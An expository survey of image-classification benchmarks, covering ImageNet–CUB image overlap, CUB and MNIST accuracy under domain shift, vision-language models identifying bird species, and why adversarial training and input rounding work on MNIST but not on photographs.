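Most CUB classifiers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and Caltech warns on the dataset's official page that some photographs are in both collections. In *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB*, the blogger guopei compared MD5 checksums, short codes that in practice match only if two files are identical, and found 23 matches. An earlier check by Max Jaderberg found 22 duplicates among CUB's 5,794 test photographs.

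The 23 overlapping photographs are 0.4% of the test set, so they could raise a score by at most 0.4 points, and only if the network recognized every duplicate and would otherwise have missed them all. The real effect is probably far smaller. For the small photographs of CIFAR-100, *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports an accuracy of 95.6% on 229 test images that are also in ImageNet and 87.5% on the rest. The same eight-point advantage on CUB's 23 photographs would mean about two more correct answers, which would raise the score by about 0.03 points.

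*A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) gives a lower count. It compared CUB's 11,788 photographs with the 14.2 million images in ImageNet-21K and found only two duplicates, with none in a test split of 2,358. Identical files are unlikely to be false matches, so this search probably missed some duplicates. Both counts are too small to matter much.

The other birds in ImageNet matter more than the duplicates. Van Horn and colleagues counted 59 bird categories there, with about 1,300 training images each. The total is about 77,000 images, about 13 times as many as in CUB's training set. A network pretrained on these images has features suited to feathers and beaks before anyone trains it on CUB, so researchers can compare two methods fairly only if both start from the same pretrained network.

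Overlap is harder to rule out with larger training collections. CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned web images, correctly names 51.9% of CUB birds without training specifically for CUB, but scores about ten points lower on newer photographs of the same species. *Locating Images*, a George Washington University blog post, tests whether the gap arises because CLIP's training data included CUB photographs. Those data are not public, so the search covered LAION-400M, a collection of 413 million images used to train an open version of CLIP. It compared images using perceptual hashes, codes that change little when someone crops or brightens a picture.

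A fairly strict threshold gave 166 matching pairs and a looser one gave 1,234, but some matches were clearly different photographs. Even if all 166 were genuine, they would cover at most 1.4% of CUB, too little to explain a gap of ten points. But the search was incomplete because some of the web images were no longer available. The newer photographs may also be harder to identify.

### Accuracy from 2011 to 2025

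The first automatic system for CUB located the parts of the bird, counted colours and local edge patterns around them, and passed the counts to a linear support vector machine. It identified 10.3% of the birds correctly. When Wah and colleagues gave the classifier the true part positions instead, accuracy rose to 17.3%. Both results used 52 training photographs per species, more than the 30 in the split that later became standard.

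A classifier that receives part positions or a bounding box at test time has an easier task than one that receives only the photograph, so their scores should be listed separately. Van Horn and colleagues reached 78% in 2015 with features from a convolutional network, but they also used bounding boxes and covered only 40 species, so their score can't be compared directly with either result from 2011.

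In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) checked computer-generated pictures of birds with a publicly available classifier that had an accuracy of 88% on the CUB test set. They chose it for convenience and didn't claim it was the best available, so the highest accuracy by then was at least 88% and probably higher. CLIP's 51.9% belongs in a third list because CLIP had much larger pretraining but used no CUB labels. Models that have to predict attributes before naming the species are also a separate case, and Saralajew and colleagues put the accuracy of widely used ones at 70% or more.

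Anderson and colleagues observe that new methods often improve on the previous best by only a few tenths of a point. At 90% accuracy on 5,794 test photographs, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/5,794), or 0.39 points. Even a paired comparison may not be precise enough to confirm such a small improvement. Suppose model A makes 580 errors and model B makes 563, an improvement of 0.29 points, and both fail on 400 of the same photographs. Then A alone fails on 180 photographs and B alone on 163, so the standard error of the difference is 0.32 points, which is larger than the improvement.

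Differences in training can also be mistaken for progress in recognizing birds. When Anderson and colleagues trained all six methods they tested with the same procedure, WS-DAN, published in 2019, outperformed the more recent SIM-Trans. They conclude that the usual rankings do not separate better methods for fine-grained classification from general improvements in optimizers, learning-rate schedules and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images).

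All 30 of Anderson and colleagues' classifiers failed on some of the same CUB photographs, including one of a pomarine jaeger, a seabird. A few may be mislabeled, and others show unusual poses, camouflaged birds or distracting objects. The researchers are most interested in the difficult photographs with no obvious problem, because a classifier should be able to get those right.

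## How the trained models perform on other digits and other birds

Classifiers trained on MNIST or CUB make many more errors on digits and birds from other sources, but the size of the increase varies. A small MNIST network misread about a fifth of the handwritten digits in another collection and nearly three-quarters of the digits in photographs of house numbers. A CUB classifier misidentified about 45% of painted birds. The networks received no further training before these tests.

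### MNIST networks on four other collections of digits

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST images and tested it on four other collections. USPS contains handwritten digits from American postal codes. MNIST-M contains MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs, so the colour varies within both the background and the stroke. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographs of house numbers, and the fourth collection contains computer-generated digits that imitate SVHN. According to *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017), the biggest remaining difference between the imitations and SVHN is the clutter behind real house numbers.

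The network had two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, which condenses small neighbourhoods of features into single values. Two fully connected layers then combined the features from all positions. Volpi and colleagues scaled every image to 32 by 32 pixels and gave the grey-scale digits three colour channels. Tests of this kind conventionally train on only 10,000 of the 60,000 MNIST images, as *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (2021) also does.

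Two other papers trained models on several collections at once and tested them on one they had left out. The table gives their results for plain training, without the special methods each paper proposes.

| Training images | Network | USPS | MNIST-M | Synthetic | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from MNIST | Small convolutional network (Volpi and colleagues) | 78.9% | 54.8% | 40.6% | 28.3% |
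| The other three of MNIST, MNIST-M, synthetic digits and SVHN | Plain baseline in *Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization* (2023) | not tested | 58.8% | 78.6% | 61.7% |
| Several digit collections | Plain baseline in *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization* (2022) | 93.7% | 63.0% | 83.6% | 70.2% |

The MNIST network classified 28.3% of house numbers correctly, which is poor but better than the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Its 21% error rate on USPS digits is more surprising, because MNIST and USPS both contain grey-scale handwriting and Volpi and colleagues call them very similar. The two people who read USPS digits in the study mentioned earlier had an average error rate of 2.5%, so the digits are mostly legible.

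According to *Maximizing Information in Domain-Invariant Representation Improves Transfer Learning* (2023), the digits in SVHN's house numbers have different shapes from MNIST's, one image can contain several digits, and the background may be blurred. The 28.3% doesn't measure how much each difference contributes.

More varied training data helped most when the added data resembled the test images. Networks trained on synthetic digits that imitate SVHN did far better on SVHN, but the improvement on MNIST-M was small. The network in the second row had trained on both MNIST digits and SVHN's photographic backgrounds, yet it misread 41% of MNIST-M images, which put MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds. The rows differ in network and amount of training data, so only large differences in their results are informative.

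The same baseline scored 95.8% on MNIST after training on the other three collections. Transfer to MNIST therefore looks much easier than transfer from it, although one of the three, MNIST-M, is made of MNIST digits.

More MNIST images don't seem to solve the problem. *Domain Generalization via Universal Non-volume Preserving Models* (2019) used 50,000 of them and reports that its method for generating extra training images still improved recognition by about 11% on SVHN and 6% on MNIST-M. Volpi and colleagues also generated extra images, by altering MNIST digits to increase the network's error while keeping its internal features for each digit close to the original ones. Training on these images raised accuracy on MNIST-M, synthetic digits and SVHN but lowered it on USPS. They suspect that preparing a network for images very different from MNIST reduces its accuracy on similar ones.

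### Why a black background matters to the classifier

Training changes a network's parameters to reduce its errors on the training images. If every training image has a black background, a network that depends on the background being black makes no extra errors, so training doesn't correct it. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which picks the digit k with the highest score:

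s_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k

Here x is the list of pixel values, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), w_k is a list of one weight per pixel, and b_k is a constant. For each training image, the usual training rule changes the weight on pixel i in proportion to (p_k − y_k)x_i, where p_k is the probability the classifier gives to digit k, and y_k is 1 if the image shows that digit and 0 otherwise.

A pixel in the extreme corner of an MNIST image is always black, so x_i = 0 and the change to its weight is zero. The weight therefore keeps its random starting value, unless training also shrinks unused weights. This does not affect the MNIST test score, because the corners are black there too. But in a photograph with a light wall in the corner, these random weights affect the scores.

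Now suppose someone inverts the image, replacing x with 1 − x, so that a white digit on black becomes a black digit on white. People can read either version. The score becomes:

s_k(1 − x) = w_k·(1 − x) + b_k = sum(w_k) − w_k·x + b_k

The image's contribution to every score, w_k·x, has changed sign, so ink that used to raise the score for a 3 now lowers it. The new term, sum(w_k), is the same for every image and includes the corner weights that training never changed.

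A toy example shows how inverting images can change a classifier's answers. Suppose a classifier separates 1s from 0s using three pixels. It computes d = 2 × centre − left − right and answers "1" when d is positive. A 1 has ink only in the centre, so d = 2. A 0 has ink only at the sides, so d = −2. Inverting the 1 puts ink only at the sides, so d = −2 and the classifier answers "0". Inverting the 0 gives d = 2, so it answers "1". If the classifier also uses corner pixels whose leftover weights sum to 3, the scores of the inverted images become −2 + 3 = 1 and 2 + 3 = 5, and it answers "1" for both.

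No choice of weights prevents this in a linear classifier. For two digits A and B, let d(x) be the score for A minus the score for B, which has the form v·x + c. Adding the values for an image and its negative gives:

d(x) + d(1 − x) = sum(v) + 2c

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the image, so call it K. If K is zero or positive and the classifier reads a B correctly, d(x) is negative, so d(1 − x) = K − d(x) is positive and the inverted B scores higher as an A. If K is negative, every correctly read A scores higher as a B after inversion. So in any pair of digits, at least one is always misread after inversion if the classifier read it correctly before. Because this applies to every pair, at least nine of the ten digits have this problem. Adding inverted images to the training set would not help, because the classifier can't represent a solution.

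A deep network can learto recognize a digit both in white on black and in black on white. Suppose a filter in its first layer detects the left edge of a white stroke by computing a weighted sum of pixels, with weights that sum to zero and no constant term. If the filter's output is 0.8, inverting the image changes it to −0.8, which many networks replace with zero before the next layer. Another filter may detect the opposite kind of edge, and later layers could treat the two alike. But all MNIST strokes are white on black, so a network can score perfectly on the training set without learning to do that.

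Centring causes a similar problem. MNIST digits are centred by their mass, so a network trained on them may misread a 1 near the edge of the frame. Convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, so when a digit moves, its features move with it. But the fully connected layers that follow have a separate weight for each position, and the weights for a vertical stroke near the edge get little training.

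### Fifteen corruptions of the same digits

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, corrupted the MNIST test digits in 15 ways, one at a time. They drew these from 31 kinds of corruption, choosing a severity for each that lowered accuracy but, judging by eye, left the digit readable. They first tested a simple convolutional network trained on clean MNIST digits. They then trained it further on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out. The table shows both results for some of the corruptions.

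| Change to the test digits | Trained on clean digits | Also trained on the 30 other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.22% | 99.06% |
| Digit shifted | 56.33% | 87.39% |
| Only the outlines kept (Canny edges) | 67.17% | 73.98% |
| Vertical stripe in the centre inverted | 91.47% | 75.36% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 96.57% |
| Digit rotated | 93.73% | 94.33% |
| Digit rescaled | 96.01% | 85.40% |
| Image brightened | 97.32% | 94.99% |
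| Shot noise (random speckle from the camera sensor) | 98.26% | 98.06% |

Shifting the digit reduced accuracy the most, which would be expected if the network depends on centring. Rotation, which older MNIST variants also test, reduced it much less at the severity Mu and Gilmer used. A larger rotation could reduce it more and would eventually turn a 6 into a 9.

Mu and Gilmer report an average accuracy of 91.21% for this network, which includes the uncorrupted images. On the 15 corruptions alone, the average is 90.7%, an error rate about 12 times that on clean digits. More than half of those errors come from two corruptions, shifted digits and outlines. On the other 13, the network averaged 95%. The overall average also depends partly on how severe Mu and Gilmer made the corruptions, so it doesn't estimate accuracy on any real source of digits.

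After fine-tuning on a single corruption, the network usually scored above 99% on it. When the network was instead trained on the other 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested on the one left out, average accuracy over all 31 rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Accuracy fell by 16 points on the inverted stripe, which changes a digit's polarity halfway across. The network had already trained on both polarities, because one of the other 30 corruptions inverts the whole image.

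Training networks to resist adversarial perturbations didn't help either. Three networks trained this way averaged 79% to 81% accuracy, but only 10% to 45% on brightened images. Mu and Gilmer cite a likely reason, which is that one such network turns each pixel black or white, with the cutoff at about the midpoint. That removes small perturbations but ruins an image whose background has become light grey. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found that accuracy on these images dropped severely for adversarially trained networks, while networks trained with random noise did better than the plain network.

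Scores labelled "MNIST-C" aren't always comparable. *RECAP* (2026) uses the name for a different set, which applies corruptions from an ImageNet benchmark, including snow and frost, at five severities each. This set has 75 corrupted test sets instead of Mu and Gilmer's 15.

### CUB classifiers on paintings and other photographs

Of the common tests for birds, CUB-Paintings has the images least like CUB's photographs. It pairs CUB with 3,047 pictures of the same 200 species. *Fine-Grained Domain Generalization with Feature Structuralization* (2024) says these include watercolours, oil paintings, pencil drawings, stamps and cartoons. Birds-31 has images more like CUB's and uses 31 species that CUB shares with NABirds and the wildlife-recording website iNaturalist.

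Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Generalization via Structuralizing Concept and Feature Space*, report the accuracy of a plainly trained ResNet, a widely used type of convolutional network, in each direction:

| Trained on | Tested on | Species | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Paintings | 200 | 54.9% |
| CUB | NABirds | 31 | 72.9% |
| iNaturalist | NABirds | 31 | 75.0% |
| CUB | iNaturalist | 31 | 54.6% |
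| NABirds | iNaturalist | 31 | 62.5% |
| iNaturalist | CUB | 31 | 85.0% |
| NABirds | CUB | 31 | 86.1% |

A publicly available classifier scores 88% on CUB's own test photographs, and a different network scores 54.9% on paintings, so the drop is probably around 30 points. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the classifier. *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains* (2022) reports that the paintings were gathered from the web and filtered by hand. A cartoonist may leave out the mark that separates two species of tern, and then even an expert could not name the bird.

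The iNaturalist result looks worse, since the classifier got 45% of the photographs wrong with only 31 species to choose from. The other rows suggest that training on CUB explains only part of the error. A classifier trained on NABirds also did badly on iNaturalist, and on NABirds the CUB classifier was only two points behind the one trained on iNaturalist. CUB also has fewer photographs of these species, 1,848 compared with 2,988 in NABirds and 2,857 in iNaturalist, which could account for some of the remaining difference.

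CUB is an easy test. Classifiers trained on either of the other collections scored at least 10 points higher on CUB than on each other's photographs. One likely reason is that the workers who filtered CUB removed many of the difficult photographs. A high CUB score may therefore overstate how well a classifier would do on an ordinary visitor's photograph, even if the species and the country are the same.

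Methods designed for such shifts recover part of the loss. Wang and colleagues divide a network's features into those shared by related species, those specific to one species and those that confuse the two, and give each group its own weight in the decision. With this method, a ResNet trained on CUB scored 67.5% on paintings and 72.8% on iNaturalist, while VMamba, a newer type of network, scored 70.9% and 81.3%. An earlier method that also uses VMamba reached 90.4% on NABirds. Wang and colleagues don't compare these results with a VMamba trained in the standard way, so the newer network may explain much of the gain.

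Their own figures may also be too favourable. They adjusted the three weights by hand and used different weights for different target collections, so test results may have influenced the choice. Every accuracy they report for their method also matches a multiple of 1/320 after rounding, such as 67.5%, which is 216 out of 320. This would be very unlikely if they had scored all 3,047 paintings, and the results for plain training don't show the pattern. If they scored only 320 images, an accuracy of 67.5% has a standard error of 2.6 points.

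Another approach lets the network adapt to unlabelled paintings before the test. *Attention Residual Fusion Network with Contrast for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports 69.6% accuracy on paintings with a ResNet adapted this way, which means the classifier still got about three birds in ten wrong.

These tests don't measure how much a CUB classifier relies on the background, because other features of the image can change too. A painting changes the background, but also the texture of the feathers and often the shape of the bird. An iNaturalist photograph may also differ in distance, light and pose. Measuring reliance on the background requires keeping the bird fixed and changing only the background, as Waterbirds does for the simpler task of telling land birds from water birds.

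The results are also weak evidence of how well the models would work on images from automatic field cameras. On iNaturalist, a person has usually pointed a camera at the bird and chosen which picture to upload. A motion-triggered camera takes pictures at night and often catches only a wing or a tail. Accuracy on such images could be far below 55%, but the tests above can't be used to estimate it.

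### General vision-language models on digits and birds

A model trained on a large part of the web can still do poorly on images unlike its training data. OpenAI reported in 2021 that one such model, CLIP, was 88% accurate on MNIST in a zero-shot test, meaning that it received no labelled digits for the task. Its 12% error rate was the same as that of the linear classifier of 1998. OpenAI found almost nothing resembling MNIST digits in CLIP's training data. The result is five years old and may not describe current models.

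InternVL3 is an openly available model that answers questions about images in words. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested it with multiple-choice questions about CUB photographs at several levels of the biological classification. Its accuracy was 99.8% when the options were different classes of animal, such as birds and insects, and 90.8% when they were different genera, such as an albatross and a gull. Accuracy fell to 61.2% for species within one genus, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross.

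InternVL3 answered 62.5% of true-or-false questions about species correctly, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Accuracy changed only slightly when Yu and colleagues expanded their templates to ten differently worded prompts, so the wording of the questions doesn't explain the low scores.

The information needed to separate the species does seem to be present inside such models. Yu and colleagues compared three ways of naming all the birds in CUB:

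| Method | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| Vision-language model fine-tuned to answer with the species name | 85.6% |
| Linear classifier trained on a vision-language model's image features | 91.7% |
| Best specialized bird classifier | 93.1% |

The linear classifier came within 1.5 points of the specialized one. This is strong evidence for feature transfer, since the image features came from general training and only the last layer was new. But all three methods used CUB labels and were tested on CUB, so the table provides no evidence about how they perform on other photographs.

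InternVL3 was also uneven at describing the birds. It matched CUB's labels 85% of the time for eye colour, 30% for wing colour and 10% for tail shape. Some mismatches could be errors in the labels, since a single worker described each bird, but label errors alone are unlikely to explain the 10% figure.

Models score much lower in a test on photographs from outside CUB. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,885 iNaturalist photographs of 3,442 species, whose identification the site's users had agreed on, and asked models that had not been trained for the task to name the bird.

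| Model | Correct species | Correct genus |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smallest version tested | 4.6% | 33.8% |
| CLIP, largest version tested | 7.7% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 52.8% |
| BioCLIP | 17.0% | 57.0% |

These figures aren't directly comparable to CLIP's 51.9% on CUB, because there are 17 times as many species and many of them live outside North America. Random guessing would be right about 0.03% of the time. The genus scores are easier to interpret, because the number of genera, 248, is close to CUB's 200 species. Genera are usually easier to tell apart than species, but no model got more than 57% right.

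Size helps to some extent. The largest CLIP model identified more images correctly than the smallest, and accuracy in MetaCLIP, a related family, rose from 6.8% for the smallest model to 11.8% for the largest. But BioCLIP, which specializes in images of living things, beat both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so relevant training images seem to matter more here than general ability. Those two general models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

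Lawrence and colleagues left out BioCLIP's successor because its training data included 57% of their test photographs. A model whose training data are secret may also have been trained on the test photographs, which could explain a good result.

Much of the missing information may be where the photograph was taken. When Lawrence and colleagues used range maps to limit the possible answers to species likely to occur at that location, the models' average score rose from 57 to 88 out of 100. The score gives credit for the correct genus as well as the correct species. This gain overstates how much a map would help a birdwatcher, because the shortened lists almost always contained only species of the correct genus, which gave away part of the answer. The remaining task is closer to telling two albatross species apart with help from geography.

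Some photographs don't show enough to identify the species. Lawrence and colleagues gathered 3,253 of these from discussions among iNaturalist users, who had concluded that the picture was too poor, the important part of the bird was hidden, or they would need to hear it. CUB has no category for such photographs. The general models could decline to answer, but their confidence barely distinguished the unanswerable photographs from the others. On a scale where 100 is perfect separation and 50 is chance, GPT-5 scored 44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46. The best model, SigLIP, scored 53, though it named only 3.7% of the species correctly.

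Whether a model declined to answer also depended on how the question was phrased. Across 15 wordings of the same request, InternVL3 declined on between roughly 3% and 23% of unanswerable photographs. Lawrence and colleagues found that poor image quality was the most common reason four openly available models gave for declining. For birds that people can tell apart only by their calls, the models almost never mentioned sound.

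## Adversarial robustness on MNIST

Adversarial training first looked successful on MNIST. Much of that success came from the fact that almost all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network can undo even a large change to a pixel by rounding it. Rounding the pixels of a photograph would also remove shades that a classifier needs. High robust accuracy on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that the same method will protect a classifier of photographs.

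### Three ways to measure a perturbation

Robust accuracy depends on the limit set on the perturbation's size, which researchers mostly measure in three ways. Let δᵢ be the change to pixel i, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

- L0 is the number of pixels that change at all.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel.

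The same image can be close to the original by one measure and far from it by another:

| Change to an MNIST image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 pixels change by 0.1 each | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.3 each | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

An L∞ limit of 0.3 allows small changes to many pixels but forbids large changes to a few. An L0 limit of 12 pixels does the opposite. None of the three distance measures matches human perception well. A person would hardly notice a digit moving one pixel sideways, but it is a large change by all three measures because pixels along the stroke edges switch between black and white.

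### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each image's loss with the loss under the worst permitted perturbation:

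min over θ of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images and ε is the size limit. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice the two steps alternate. An algorithm perturbs a batch of training images, and the trainer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on them.

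Nobody can try every perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps that raise the loss and brings it back inside the limit if a step exceeds it. Because PGD might miss the worst case, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses were tightly clustered with no extreme outliers, which suggests that searches of this kind seldom overlook a much more damaging perturbation, though another kind of search might still find one.

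They applied the method to MNIST with ε = 0.3 and to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255 (about 0.03).

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | MNIST, limit 0.3 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| A single large step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as used in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Longer PGD, with 20 restarts on MNIST | 89.3% | 45.8% |

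An ordinary MNIST network of the same design classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% after a single-step attack, so adversarial training made a large difference. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about half as high as on MNIST, even though the perturbations were almost ten times smaller. These are historical results, but a year later *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) still described the CIFAR-10 figure as the best published.

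The accuracies fall as the attack gets stronger. Robust accuracy measured in any such test is only an upper bound, because a better attack may fool the network on images that survived the earlier ones. Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small MNIST network against PGD, it gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make the same design accurate.

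### A first layer that had become a threshold

The MNIST network was small enough for its creators to look at most of its parameters. The first layer had 32 filters, but only three did anything, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter doesn't detect edges or strokes. It computes

ReLU(αx − β)

for each pixel x separately, where α and β are constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, every pixel darker than 0.5 becomes 0. A pixel that starts below 0.2 can't reach 0.5 if the limit is 0.3, so the rest of the network receives the same zero whatever the attacker does to it.

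The network therefore worked on three copies of the image, each thresholded at a different brightness. A second adversarially trained network, started from different random parameters, learned the same kind of filter. In both networks, the last layer's constants, which add a fixed bonus or penalty to each digit's score, were unusually uneven. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack and that the networks had become biased against predicting them.

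Adversarial training found the thresholds without anyone programming them, and they were an effective defence. But they take advantage of how MNIST images look and do not require the network to learn more about what makes a 3 a 3. Reliance on thresholds is also consistent with the poor results of adversarially trained networks on the brightened digits of MNIST-C.

### Why rounding protects an MNIST digit

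Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, found that about 82% of MNIST pixels are near 0 and 8% are near 1, with the remaining 10% spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. An average 784-pixel image therefore has about 643 nearly black pixels, 63 nearly white ones and 78 grey ones, which are mostly the anti-aliased edges of strokes.

Suppose a classifier first rounds each pixel p to 1 if p ≥ 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. An attacker can change p by at most ε.

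If a pixel's value p is greater than 0.5 + ε, the lowest value the attacker can reach, p − ε, is still above 0.5, so the pixel rounds to 1 before and after the attack.

If p < 0.5 − ε, even the highest value, p + ε, is below 0.5, so the pixel rounds to 0 both times.

So rounding removes the perturbation from any pixel for which |p − 0.5| > ε. At ε = 0.3, these are the pixels below 0.2 or above 0.8. A black pixel can rise to 0.3 and still round to black, and a white one can fall to 0.7 and still round to white. A pixel of 0.6 isn't safe, because the attacker can lower it to 0.3. If every pixel in an image is below 0.2 or above 0.8, the classifier receives the same rounded image under every permitted attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet, so its answer provably can't change.

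Most MNIST images have pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. If the grey pixels are spread evenly, three-quarters of them, or about 59 per image, fall in that range. The attacker can set each of these to black or white, which may be enough to thicken or break a stroke. Rounding therefore reduces the number of pixels the attacker can exploit from 784 to a few dozen, but it doesn't solve the problem.

The limit of 0.3 also matters, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give that grey image a single label, so it can be right for only about one digit in ten. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, a result that is possible only if the attack was too weak.

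### Why photographs have no such threshold

Rounding at 0.5 would remove most small perturbations from a photograph too. If its pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perturbation of up to 8/255 could change the rounded value of only about 6% of them. But rounding can also remove detail needed to classify the photograph. An MNIST digit is still the same digit in black and white, but the difference between two species of tern may be a shade of grey, and both shades could round to white.

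A classifier could keep more shades by using more thresholds, but each threshold adds a brightness level near which a small change can alter the shade. With 15 evenly spaced thresholds, which give 16 shades, about 94% of the brightness range is within 8/255 of a threshold, so an attacker making changes of that size can again alter almost every pixel's shade. This tradeoff doesn't arise on MNIST because two shades are enough to read a digit and few pixels have a brightness between them.

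A designer might instead look for some other property that small perturbations can't change. Eykholt and colleagues tried this on traffic signs, with a program that finds a sign's main colour and rejects labels that don't match it. Their attacks made a classifier mistake stop signs for blue or yellow signs, and the colour check caught more than 93% of these errors. But those attacks targeted only the classifier. When the researchers examined the colour program itself, its answer stayed the same for only about 75% of the stop-sign images under the perturbations they tried. The check also can't catch confusion between two red signs, and bird species have no agreed colour code that a similar check could use.

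### Adding the threshold by hand

If thresholds explain the MNIST result, adding them to an ordinary network should provide much of the benefit without adversarial training. Eykholt and colleagues tested this with the same network design and an L∞ limit of 0.3:

| Training | Clean digits | Robust accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.17% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with rounding at 0.5 | 98.93% | 74.64% |
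| Adversarial | 98.04% | 89.72% |
| Adversarial, with rounding at 0.5 | 99.29% | about 91% |

Rounding the inputs, which takes one line of code, raised robust accuracy from zero to almost 75%. It was also more accurate than adversarial training when the attacker exceeded the limit used in training. At a perturbation of 0.35, the adversarially trained network fell to 34.88% accuracy, while an ordinary network with rounding still had 64.11% and a network using both methods had 87.13%. Adversarial training took 273 minutes to reach 90% robust accuracy without rounding and 19 minutes with it.

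Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand, but PGD fooled it on every test image. One possible reason is that a filter of the form ReLU(αx − β) hides changes to dark pixels but passes on changes to bright ones, whereas rounding hides both. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a white pixel produces 0.5, and an attacker can reduce that to 0.2.

Schmidt and colleagues compared datasets and offered a theory of why thresholds help. In one of their models, each pixel is −1 or +1, and each of two classes has a template. The second template is the first with every sign flipped. Each pixel in an image matches the template for that image's class slightly more than half the time.

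Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each −1 or +1, and each independently matches the sign expected for the correct class with probability 55%. A linear classifier can score a class by adding up the pixel values, after flipping the sign of those expected to be −1. The correct class scores 0.1 × 784 = 78.4 on average, with a standard deviation of about 28, so its score is positive for 99.8% of images. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.2 in the harmful direction, these small changes together lower the score by 0.2 × 784 = 156.8. The average becomes −78.4, and the classifier is right for only 0.2% of images. Rounding each pixel to −1 or +1 first removes every change and restores accuracy to 99.8%. This defense works against any change smaller than 1 on this scale, or 0.5 if pixels range from 0 to 1.

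In their other model, pixel values vary continuously around the template, following a normal distribution, so there are no fixed values to round them to. One training image can be enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. But Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for robustness to perturbations within a fixed L∞ limit, every learning method needs a number of training images that grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels. Robustness can therefore require very different amounts of data on two datasets that are equally easy to classify.

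Their experiments are limited but agree with the theory. On MNIST, a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for a given robust accuracy. At a limit of 0.1, it made an ordinary network nearly as robust as the best published ones. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of layer made no significant difference.

On CIFAR-10, unlike on MNIST, robustness also failed to generalize. An adversarially trained network could withstand attacks on almost all of its training photographs but on only 47% of the test photographs. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images of house numbers, robust accuracy kept rising with the number of images after ordinary accuracy had levelled off. A shortage of photographs may therefore explain part of the gap between CIFAR-10 and MNIST. This is compatible with the threshold explanation, since in the theory near-binary pixels make a small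 dataset sufficient.

### Changing the pixels while keeping the task

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways besides their pixel values. To isolate the effect of those values, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered the pixels of each dataset to resemble the other's while keeping the images recognizable (*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*). They trained and tested a new network on every version, so the experiment tests method transfer.

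Blurring the outside of each stroke makes MNIST greyer. If the blur averages blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, a black pixel beside a straight white edge changes from 0 to 0.33, because three of the nine pixels in its block are white. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can now push it past 0.5, which was impossible when it was black. On these blurred versions, ordinary accuracy barely changed, but robust accuracy after adversarial training dropped significantly. On a version of MNIST with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1, robust accuracy was almost the same as ordinary accuracy.

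For CIFAR-10 they did the reverse and pushed the pixels towards 0 and 1:

new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same, and at p = 16 a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.91. Raising p from 2 to 16 increased robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.2% to 79.7%, but lowered the same networks' clean accuracy from 85.4% to 80.0%. Lowering p to 1, which makes the pixels greyer, reduced robust accuracy to 33.0%.

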